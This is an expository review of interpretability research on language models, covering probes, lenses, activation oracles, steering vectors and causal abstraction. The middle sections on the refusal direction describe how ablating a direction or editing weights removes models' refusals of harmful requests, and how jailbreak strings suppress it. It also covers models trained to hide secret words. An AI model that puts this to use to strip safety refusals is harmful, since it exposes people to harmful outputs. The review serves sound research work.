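Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context, in eleven languages. BERT's activations should contain at least as much information as fastText's vectors, because the word, and hence its fastText vector, can in principle be worked out from them. But the probes recovered more information from BERT in only five of the languages, and in Turkish the estimate for BERT was 0.13 bits lower than for fastText. The probes could not extract all the information in BERT's activations with the training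 data they had. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a rigorous account of how *easy* information is to extract.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed one. They choose a family V of decoders, such as all linear classifiers, and define

H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average loss any decoder in V can reach when it predicts Y from R,
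I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without access to R. If V contains every possible function, this is the ordinary measure of information. With a smaller family, it is the information that those decoders can use.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) used this theory to answer Pimentel and colleagues. An encrypted document carries as much ordinary information about its topic as the plain text, because someone with unlimited effort could break the code. But the plain text is far more useful to a reader without the key. Decryption creates usable information, and so can a layer of a neural network. On this view the proof is correct, but it concerns a quantity that probing was never meant to measure.

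The two-number network gives an exact example. Let a and s each be 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The network answers "hot" when their signs differ and "cold" when they match, so the answer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. A linear probe on (a, s) can do no better than predict 50–50, so its loss is 1 bit and the information usable by linear probes is zero. A probe that can multiply a by s recovers the full bit. One layer later, the network has replaced a with y, and a linear probe can read the answer from the sign of y. The linearly usable information has risen from 0 bits to 1, although the ordinary information is 1 bit at both layers.

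Steering adds the same vector αv to every activation at a layer. A linear probe can cancel this shift by changing its bias, since A(h + αv) + (b − αAv) = Ah + b. The best linear probe trained at that layer to predict the same labels therefore performs exactly as well with steering as without it, so steering cannot make an answer linearly readable there if it wasn't already. Any improvement has to appear in later layers, after the model has computed something with the shifted activation.

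Usable information also depends on what the decoder already has. Hewitt and colleagues trained one probe on a word's input vector alone and another on the input vector together with a later activation. The difference in performance measures the usable information that the later layer adds. In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, ordinary comparisons suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. The new method showed that only the part available from the isolated word faded, while the part that depended on context lasted much deeper into the network.

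The theory does not specify which decoders to put in V, and Hewitt and colleagues treat that choice as a hypothesis about how the network stores the property. If we want to know what the model can use, V should match what its later layers can decode. Harding's small linear probes are one guess at what those layers can decode.

### Removing what a probe finds

Even a selective probe shows only that information is available. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) ran an early test of whether a model uses that information. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's activations, then removed the directions the classifier relied on from every activation. They repeated this with new classifiers until no linear classifier did better than guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction step. If BERT had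 been using the property there, its predictions should get worse.

BERT's word-prediction accuracy was about 94 percent before any deletion. As a control, Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Guessing the commonest label (%) | Word prediction after removing the property (%) | Word prediction after removing random directions (%) |
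|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could detect where a phrase starts 85 percent of the time, but removing that information did not harm the model. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much removal hurt the model. Six is a small sample, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a model may not use information a probe can read.

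The large drops are harder to interpret. To remove the fine part-of-speech tags, Elazar and colleagues deleted 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions, but random deletion on that scale also lowered accuracy, to 56.5 percent. They therefore gave the correct tags back to the damaged model and retrained its output step, which restored accuracy to 92.7 percent. The same repair reached only 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so that deletion must have removed other information too.

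The phrase-boundary result is also limited because BERT's input in these runs included the word it was predicting, which makes prediction easy. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.7 percent. Removing information about phrase endings lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for removing random directions. BERT may also use phrase boundaries only in layers before the last one.

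A model can use information that a linear probe fails to detect. In the two-number network, a linear probe on (a, s) is at chance, yet the next layer computes the answer. Elazar and colleagues' assumption that a model cannot be using information if a probe does no better than chance is therefore too strong. Like Harding's test, amnesic probing works only on information that a probe has already found. Later studies compared probe accuracy with causal effect more directly.

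### Translating a middle layer into words

The logit lens can return any word in the vocabulary, but it assumes that a middle layer already uses the output format. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that this assumption often fails. The logit lens gave no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In one example from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, nothing interpretable appeared before layer 21.

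The tuned lens adds a translation step. For each layer, researchers train a matrix A and an offset b, and compute

scores = W(Ah + b).

They choose A and b so that the resulting word probabilities match the model's own final probabilities as closely as possible on ordinary text, which requires no human labels. In the two-number network, suppose a middle layer kept its evidence for "hot" in s, and later layers moved it to a. The output matrix gives s no weight, so the logit lens would not show the evidence, but a matrix that swaps the two numbers would recover it. The tuned lens matched the model's final output more closely than the logit lens did, and it predicted the actual next words better.

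But the tuned lens uses the same translation for every input at a given layer. It can undo a change of format, but it can't apply a rule like "reverse a when s is positive", whose effect depends on the input. It also learns to predict the model's final output, so it could rely on information in the activation that the model doesn't use. To address this, the tuned lens paper showed that the features with the most influence on the lens's output also influence the model. The Jacobian lens, a later readout, bases the translation itself on causal effects.

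### Asking questions about an activation

A ranked list of words can't express much more than a topic. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models to answer questions about activations. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study, and using one takes four steps:

1. Run the target model on a prompt and save some of its activations, for example from halfway up the network.
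2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains a placeholder token for each saved activation, followed by a question, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment.
3. After the oracle's second layer, add each saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder: h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The formula in step 3 is the steering formula with v rescaled to the length of h. The oracle receives the direction of v but not its length, so a steering vector at strength 1 and the same vector at strength 5 would give it the same input.

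Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples, which included questions about hidden instructions that the target model had received, yes-or-no classification questions, and tasks that involved predicting the words just before or after the saved activations. In one of their tests on models with secrets, they used versions of Gemma-2-9B that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method.

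An oracle could often identify the topic of a model's fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, from the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same harmless prompt. A steering vector is also a difference of activations, so being a difference does not by itself make a vector unreadable.

### Descriptions good enough to rebuild an activation

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, which limits it to facts that researchers can check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement. Their method uses two copies of a language model. The *verbalizer* takes an activation h and writes a description z in English. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. The loss is the average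 squared error,

L = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation, and training rewards the ones that lead to better reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report success as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/L₀, where L is the reconstruction error and L₀ is the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than that guess, and 1 is perfect. They first trained both copies on summaries of text, which brought the score to 0.3–0.4. The main training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

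Those numbers are impressive for a description of a few hundred words, but we can't tell from them which parts of the activation the description captures. Suppose that in the two-number network the variance of a is 100 and the variance of s is 1. A description that gave the exact value of a but omitted s, the negation switch, would still explain 100/101 of the variance, or about 99 percent. A readout trained on this loss may therefore miss a direction that has low variance but controls behavior.

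The loss also doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. In some early runs without the initial training on summaries, the text turned to gibberish while the reconstructions improved. Paraphrasing the finished system's descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that the system did not rely on a hidden code.

The descriptions contain false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. This makes sense if the reconstructor uses the name of a Korean chronicle as a sign of Korean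 history in general, because a wrong but specific claim would then work as well as a vague but true one. Consistent with this, deleting a false but relevant claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one.

These checks cover only claims about the input text. The interesting claims are about the model and can't be looked up, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some of them by intervention. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally ends with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of that first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two results.

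The edit worked about half the time. When it was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house", though some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". This is evidence that the description had picked up something the model was using to plan its rhyme. But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector may just have made mouse-related words more likely.

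In a more convincing experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the vector difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random vector had less effect. The edit changed only one word and did not add a number or the word "odd". The vector must therefore have changed something the model used to choose its answer.

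### The model's state or its input

A readout can be correct without giving us any information about the model. Suppose an oracle receives the model's activations on the prompt "The currency of the United States" and answers "dollar". It may have found "dollar" in the activations, or it may have inferred from them that the prompt was about American currency and supplied the answer from its own knowledge.

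*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether verbalizers provide "privileged" information, meaning information that is available from the activations but not from the prompt. The researchers gave the same questions to a model that saw only the text of the prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, the text-only model and a verbalizer trained in the same way as an oracle both scored 0.64 across six kinds of facts, such as currencies and athletes' sports. An untrained verbalizer scored 0.38. With Ministral, the text-only model did better than either verbalizer. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations. Answering from these reconstructions matched the trained verbalizer on most tasks.

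They next fine-tuned the target model, but not the verbalizers, on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and games, then asked the verbalizers about those people. Every verbalizer scored zero on every attribute. In a later test, they taught the facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. The verbalizers then gave the right answers between 12 and 50 percent of the time, reporting facts the target had never learned as the content of its activations.

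This is the clearest evidence that a fluent readout can be false, and that checking its answers against the world would not reveal the error. The zeros in the earlier test are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues trained a simple probe on activations from a similar experiment, and it was right only 18 to 38 percent of the time when choosing among at most ten answers per attribute. The facts may have been hard for any decoder to find in those activations.

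The secret-word test avoids much of this problem. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on twenty secret words, using identical prompts for each word. Without the activations, an oracle would receive the same input every time and could be right only 5 percent of the time. The oracles were right between 17 and 65 percent of the time, depending on the oracle and how answers were collected. So oracles can report information that isn't in the prompt. But this doesn't show that the target model was using the secret word at that moment, since fine-tuning can leave a trace of the word in activations even when the conversation is about something else.

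Auditors can better judge which of an oracle's answers to trust by repeating the question than by asking how confident it is. When Torrielli and colleagues had each oracle state its confidence from 0 to 100, one wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each question about a secret word and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 percent but discarded about four-fifths of the cases. Agreement can't expose an error that the oracle makes consistently, such as filling in an answer from its own knowledge.

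### When the readout is blank

Oracles also fail to report information that is in the activations. Torrielli and colleagues re-examined cases where an oracle had written a wrong answer, often something generic like "secret" or "password". They gave it the same activations again, but scored each of the twenty possible words instead of letting it write freely. The right word scored highest in a third to a half of these cases. For the oracle built on Gemma-2-9B, this change raised accuracy from 22 to 59 percent.

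The choice of layer can matter just as much. With a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the oracle's accuracy was 6 percent on activations from halfway up the network and 41 percent on activations from three-quarters of the way up. Even the rule for turning scores into answers can produce a null result. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle whether a model was being sycophantic, or telling the user what they wanted to hear. The oracle tended to answer "No" to everything and got exactly half the questions right, no better than guessing. But when they compared how strongly it favored "Yes" over "No" from case to case, its AUROC was 0.83.

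An oracle's own training can cause it to miss information in a model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned models to hide one of five words, then trained oracles on those models' activations. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for one trained on a model hiding a different word and 35 percent for one trained on a model hiding the same word.

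A linear probe on one of the oracle's late layers could still identify which of the five words it was far more often than chance, so the word was still represented there. When Bersia and Gaintseva undid the fine-tuning in a group of the oracle's middle layers, the word became more likely to appear in its answers. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the word because it was present in every training activation but never part of a correct answer. The experiment used one small model and five words, so we don't know how common such blind spots are.

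A blank readout therefore depends on both the activation and the decoder. The most useful check is to try the same decoder on something it ought to be able to read, or another decoder on the same activation. Bersia and Gaintseva could attribute the failure to the oracle because a different oracle had read the same activations. The evidence for the capitals vector is more mixed. Todd and colleagues' vector for capitals in GPT-J did project to the names of cities, so the output matrix can sometimes read vectors of this kind. But Nadaf added the Llama vector at the fourth of 32 layers, and the logit lens is least likely to work at early layers. A blank readout from the logit lens alone would be weak evidence that the vector has no content.

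## What steering shows

A successful steering experiment is evidence that researchers can control a model's behavior, but they often use it to support claims about what the model represents. It looks like firmer evidence than a readout with no readable content, because the researcher changes one thing and the behavior changes with it. The best-known case is a vector that makes chat models refuse requests.

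### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one direction in each of 13 open chat models that controls whether the model refuses. They recorded activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the two means at every layer and each formatting token after the instruction. They then picked the vector whose removal most reduced refusals on another set of instructions, provided that adding it caused refusals and removing it left the model's predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where removing a vector might prevent refusals only by blocking the "I" of "I cannot".

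The two interventions are

adding: h′ = h + r, at one layer,
removing: h′ = h − (r̂ · h)r̂, at every layer,

where r̂ is r rescaled to length 1. Removal, also called ablation, erases whatever the activation has along r. If r̂ is (0, 1), the state (3, 4) becomes (3, 0).

Arditi and colleagues scored refusal by the log-odds that a response starts with a typical refusal token. In Llama-3 8B, the average score was −9.7 on harmful instructions with the direction removed and 7.7 on harmless ones with it added, which correspond to refusal probabilities of about 0.006 percent and 99.95 percent. In Llama-3 70B, adding the direction raised the score to only 0.13, or about 53 percent. These scores somewhat overstate the effects because they come from the instructions used to choose the direction, but both effects also appeared on 100 new instructions of each kind. With the direction added, Gemma 7B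 refused to list the benefits of yoga because yoga can be dangerous.

They also made the removal permanent by editing the weights so that no part of the model could write along r. On 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, the edited Qwen 7B complied 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 7.0 percent before the edit. The edited Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9 originally, so the edit had not broken the model. For Llama-2 7B, however, the effect depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. The edited model complied 22.6 percent of the time with its default system prompt and 79.9 percent without it.

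Arditi and colleagues also measured activations in Qwen 1.8B without steering the model. Activations on harmful instructions normally lie far along the refusal direction. Appending a nonsense string that gets the model to comply moved them back almost to the level of harmless instructions, while a random string of the same length did not. This is evidence that the direction matters even without steering, although the evidence comes from one model and one string. Arditi and colleagues call it a refusal direction because of what it does, and allow that it may represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning.

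### Adding, removing and changing the dose

If adding a vector produces a behavior, the addition is sufficient for that behavior in the conditions tested. If removing the vector's direction stops the behavior, the behavior depends on something along that direction. Neither result implies the other. Suppose a model refuses when either of two numbers, p and q, is above 1. Raising p above 1 causes a refusal, but erasing p doesn't prevent one on prompts where q is above 1. If the model instead refuses only when both are above 1, erasing p always prevents refusal, but raising p doesn't cause one on prompts where q is low.

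Removing r sets the model's value along it to zero, which may not be a normal value. If harmless instructions average 5 along r and harmful ones average 9, zero puts the model in a state that neither kind of instruction produces.

Dose-response tests vary the steering strength, α, and measure how the effect changes. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) require that the probability of refusal rise steadily with α for a refusal direction, and that removing the direction work cleanly. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), one vector had its intended effect in 0 percent of tests at strength 2, 16 percent at 4, 80 percent at 6 and 98 percent at 8, while a random direction never exceeded 1 percent. The comparison rules out the possibility that a push in any direction would have worked. The curve shows the strengths at which the vector controls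 the behavior, but not whether the model ever reaches those values without steering.

Adding vectors and removing them can lead to very different conclusions about the same vectors. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed eleven refusal directions, each from a different kind of request. Many were far from parallel. In Gemma-2-9B, the typical cosine between two of them was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The table gives some results for Qwen-7B-Chat. For the adding test, the researchers chose prompts so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each kind.

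| Requests used to compute the direction | Harmful prompts refused after adding (%) | Harmless prompts refused after adding (%) | Refusals of harmful prompts undone by removing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the model as a human | 96 | 100 | 1.3 |
| Exceed the model's abilities | 97 | 100 | 0.9 |
| Lack necessary information | 50 | 47 | 1.3 |
| Ask for hate speech | 97 | 100 | 6.5 |
| Unsafe | 93 | 98 | 59.5 |
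| Harmless but sound dangerous | 96 | 100 | 73.5 |

Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all act as one shared control knob. With one exception in this table, adding any of them made the model refuse nearly every harmless prompt. But refusal rates that high leave little room for differences between the directions to appear. At lower strengths the curves were similar, though directions from requests unrelated to safety took effect more gradually.

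Removing different directions had clearly different effects. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds undid 87.1 percent of refusals, more than removing any single kind's direction, so the kinds seem to share a component that most of the individual directions capture poorly. Even when the refusal rates matched, the replies differed in ways that a score recording only whether the model refused does not capture. Directions from requests that treat the model as human led it to stress that it isn't human, while others led to moral judgments or professional disclaimers.

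### More than one refusal direction

Wollschläger and colleagues went looking for other directions by gradient descent, training each one to cause refusals when added and prevent them when removed, with little effect on harmless requests. They found cones of up to five dimensions, meaning sets

λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0,

in which directions generally control refusal, though less reliably as the number of dimensions grows. The b's are at right angles to each other, but that does not make them independent. Removing one of two perpendicular directions changed how strongly later layers expressed the other. When the researchers added a requirement that removing either direction leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer, they still found several that worked. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four of these together was more effective than removing the original difference of means.

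The result from Wollschläger and colleagues is good evidence against there being only one direction. It is weaker evidence for several separate mechanisms, because they trained every direction toward the same target responses, which they had generated using the original direction.

As summarized in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A model can apparently still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing. This also revises the interpretation of the original direction, since a vector computed by contrasting harmful with harmless instructions could easily mix harmfulness with refusal.

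### Can behavior single out a vector?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a steering vector's effects can never tell us which vector is the right one. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output score changes as we nudge each entry of the activation. For small α, steering with v changes the scores by about αJv. If Jv₀ = 0, then

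J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect. The vectors that J sends to zero form its null space. If it contains any vector besides zero, it contains infinitely many, and so infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent to v.

The algebra is correct, but steering rarely makes only a small change. In the two-number network, small changes to s have no effect at (2, −1), so (0, 2) is in the null space there. By the argument, adding (−4, 0) should therefore be equivalent to adding (−4, 2). But adding (−4, 0) takes the network to (−2, −1), where it answers "cold", while adding (−4, 2) also flips the negation switch and takes it to (−2, 1), where it answers "hot".

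The null space can also change from one input to the next. For example, if a network's output is y = as, its derivatives are (s, a). At (1, 1) the null space consists of the multiples of (1, −1), and at (1, −1) it consists of the multiples of (1, 1). Only the zero vector is in both, so testing both inputs can distinguish vectors that are equivalent on either one alone.

For the conclusion to hold generally, there must be directions that the model ignores on every input. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated how many there are from activations on 200 prompts, and found that the activations of Llama-3.1-8B varied noticeably along only 57 of 4,096 dimensions at an early layer. But 200 activations can vary along at most 199 dimensions around their average, so this method would find a large "null space" in any model of that size. Steering along a direction may also affect the output even if activations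 seldom vary along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not shown that the directions with little variation are the same as the directions the model ignores.

Their behavioral tests covered two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They scored the steered text with classifiers and compared vectors using Cohen's d, the difference in average score divided by the standard deviation. They counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. In the first test, they changed v by adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1. With ten random vectors, the average d was between 0.06 and 0.19 for every trait and model. How much this shows depends on the length of v. If v had length 10, the addition would turn it by less than 6 degrees, and we would expect similar scores whether or not the model has a large null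 space.

An appendix has a fairer test, with perpendicular vectors as long as v. In Qwen, steering toward formality moved the output scores a distance of 43.7, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them another 40.9. A vector in the null space would have barely moved them. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that 40.9 is less than 57.8, the distance between the scores under v and under a random vector of the same length. The ratio of these two kinds of distance is 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen, but even a model that responded equally to every direction would give about 0.71, because two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times as far apart as either one is long. The Llama results support their case somewhat better, since the perpendicular vector moved the scores 54 to 84 percent as far as v did.

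The most striking result involves two sentiment vectors for Llama. One was a difference of means, and the other was the direction along which the activations varied most. They pointed in substantially opposed directions (cosine −0.54), yet the difference between their effects was small (d = 0.19). This could mean that they have equal effects or that neither has much effect. If unsteered text scored 0.60 for positive sentiment and the two vectors gave 0.61 and 0.62, d could be just as small. We need to compare each vector with no steering to tell which is true. The sign of the second vector is also arbitrary, because activations vary equally along a direction and its opposite, so the same analysis could have returned a vector with a cosine of +0.54.

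Some other results are evidence against equivalence. Across fifty perpendicular directions, the average d for sentiment was 0.29 in Qwen and 0.27 in Llama, above the researchers' threshold. In another test, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The researchers attribute this to noisier classifier scores, but d divides the difference by the standard deviation, so extra noise should normally make d smaller for a given difference.

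Even if the argument succeeded completely, behavior would still determine the vector up to the null space. Suppose J keeps the first two of three coordinates and drops the third. Then every vector (2, 3, z) has the same effect, so experiments can establish the 2 and the 3 but not z. A researcher who knew the null space could set z to zero and get a unique answer.

However, the ambiguity matters for reading a vector. At a middle layer, the output matrix W differs from J, so Wv₀ can be nonzero even when Jv₀ is zero. Two vectors with the same first-order effect could therefore project to different words, or only one of them could project to sensible words.

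### Eight hundred ways to produce code

Goldman-Wetzler and Turner gave a more convincing demonstration in 2024, because they compared vectors at full strength. They started with a vector at layer 8 of Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat that makes the model answer in computer code, even when someone asks it how to build a bomb. They used gradient descent to look for other vectors that produced similar activations at layer 16, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Layer 8 has 2,048 dimensions, and more than 800 of the vectors they found still made the model write code.

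The 800 vectors could all work through a single direction, c, so they don't show that the model represents code in 800 ways. The squared cosines between c and any set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so 800 vectors could each have a cosine of 1/√800, or about 0.035, with c. A vector of length 20 would then still push the activation by 0.7 along c. The new vectors were about 20 long, compared with 7 for the original, and those the researchers shortened to 7 stopped producing code. Averages of many vectors also failed at first, but averaging perpendicular vectors gives a shorter vector, and lengthening the averages restored the effect for code.

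This simple account leaves out the nonlinear layers in between, and it may be wrong. But it still shows that counting vectors is a poor way to count mechanisms. It also shows that we can infer little from finding one vector, since a researcher who had found the 300th vector first could have reported it as the model's "code direction" with the same behavioral evidence.

### Averages, inputs and detection

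Most steering results are averages over many prompts. Tan and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each input separately and found that it varied a great deal, and that for some inputs it was the opposite of what was intended. An average can hide such differences, as it did for the negation switch. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as a case where a probe reads a property accurately from a direction but steering along that direction does not reliably change behavior.

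AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, scores methods separately on detecting a concept in text and on steering a model to write about it. Differences of means and linear probes both detected concepts well, but the probes' directions were much worse for steering than the differences of means. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model better than any vector method.

The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best direction for steering it, even when the model stores the concept in a simple way. Suppose an activation is (c + n, n), where c is the concept's value and n is an unrelated quantity. A probe that reads c exactly subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But when c alone rises by 1, the activation moves by (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) would therefore lower n as well as raise c. The difference in mean activation between inputs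 with high and low c points along (1, 0), as long as n has the same average in both groups.

### Splitting a steering vector into parts

A vector that steers a model toward one behavior can also contain a separable part that makes the model more vulnerable to attack. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that steering a model toward sycophancy raised the average success rate of attacks on its safety training by 10.6 percentage points. The researchers had already learned a safety-degrading direction for each of three other behaviors, and removing the average of those directions from the sycophancy vector cut the increase to 4.7 points while preserving the effect on sycophancy. Removing a direction learned for the sycophancy vector itself brought attack success below its unsteered level.

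Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, propose a more general method:

1. Match each activation from text with the target behavior to the most similar activation from text without it, and subtract.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a network that learns a set of vectors and rebuilds each difference as a sum of a few of them.
3. Steer the model with each learned vector, and have another language model describe how the responses changed.
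4. Keep the vectors that are relevant, distinct from one another, and whose descriptions fit the model's responses to new instructions.

In a vector for unsafe responses, the method found parts related to rejecting requests. Removing those parts changed the model's behavior in a targeted way.

The labels in this method come from steering, so they describe a part's effects and don't decode its content. They are still useful, because steering could label a part that projects to no sensible words. The last step also discards parts that nobody can describe, so clear labels on the remaining parts don't mean that the whole vector is interpretable. There may also be more than one way to split the vector. For example, (2, 2) is two steps along (1, 0) plus two along (0, 1), but it is also two steps along (1, 1). Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that sparse autoencoders in general give one economical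 description of activations, and that further evidence is needed to show that it is the right one.

### A claim about control

Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate the limits of evidence from interventions. An intervention can show that changing certain activations changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will extend to new jailbreaks.

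A steering result supports a claim about control within a stated range of inputs, steering strengths and outcomes. For example, there is strong evidence that removing the refusal direction makes Qwen 7B comply with most HarmBench requests. The same claim is true of Llama-2 7B only without its default system prompt.

Such claims are sometimes enough. An attacker who wants a model to stop refusing doesn't have to know whether r represents harm, danger or nothing in particular. But to say that a model refuses *because of* its activity along r, a researcher also needs evidence about what r does without steering. Arditi and colleagues' experiment with the nonsense string provides a little of that evidence.

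## Testing a hypothesized algorithm by swapping activations

Most steering experiments test one prediction, for example that adding a certain vector will make the model refuse. A researcher with a hypothesis about *how* a network does its task can test many more. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network computes two intermediate results and then compares them. For every pair of inputs, the researcher should then be able to predict how replacing one of those results with its value from the other input will change the output. Such tests are based on the theory of causal abstraction, which is the most demanding form of the intervention standard.

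Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) set out the mathematics of this method in *Causal Abstraction*. They point out that in one sense we already know every causal fact about a neural network, because we can look up all its weights, but we lack a short algorithm that is faithful to those facts. In their theory, an algorithm is faithful if changing its variables has the same effects as changing the corresponding parts of the network.

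### An algorithm and a network that match

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both pairs differ. If we write each object as 0 or 1, a natural algorithm is

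B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0,
B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0,
C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0,

where C = 1 means "yes".

Their network receives the same four numbers, x₁ to x₄. It uses the function ReLU(n), which returns n if n is positive and 0 otherwise. The first hidden layer has four units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),
h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

The second hidden layer compares the two pairs, and the output y combines its units:

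k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂),
k₃ = h₁ + h₂, k₄ = h₃ + h₄,
y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄).

The network's answer is "yes" if y is 0 and "no" if y is positive. The last two weights have to be negative because, with +0.99, the input (1, 0, 1, 0), in which both pairs differ, would give y = 1.98 and the wrong answer.

The hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ together play the role of B₁, with equal values meaning 1, and that h₃ and h₄ play the role of B₂. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm. To test this, a researcher runs the network on a base input but replaces the values of h₁ and h₂ with those from a run on a source input. This is called an interchange intervention. The researcher then makes the same swap in the algorithm, giving B₁ its value from the source input, and compares the network's answer with the algorithm's.

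| Run | B₁, B₂ | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| (1, 1, 1, 1), first pair's result from (1, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | yes |
| (1, 0, 1, 0), first pair's result from (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |

In the first swap, the outputs of the network and the algorithm both change from "yes" to "no". That is weak evidence by itself, because the source run also outputs "no" and the swap might have copied that output. The second swap rules this out, since both original runs output "yes" and the combined run outputs "no", as the algorithm predicts.

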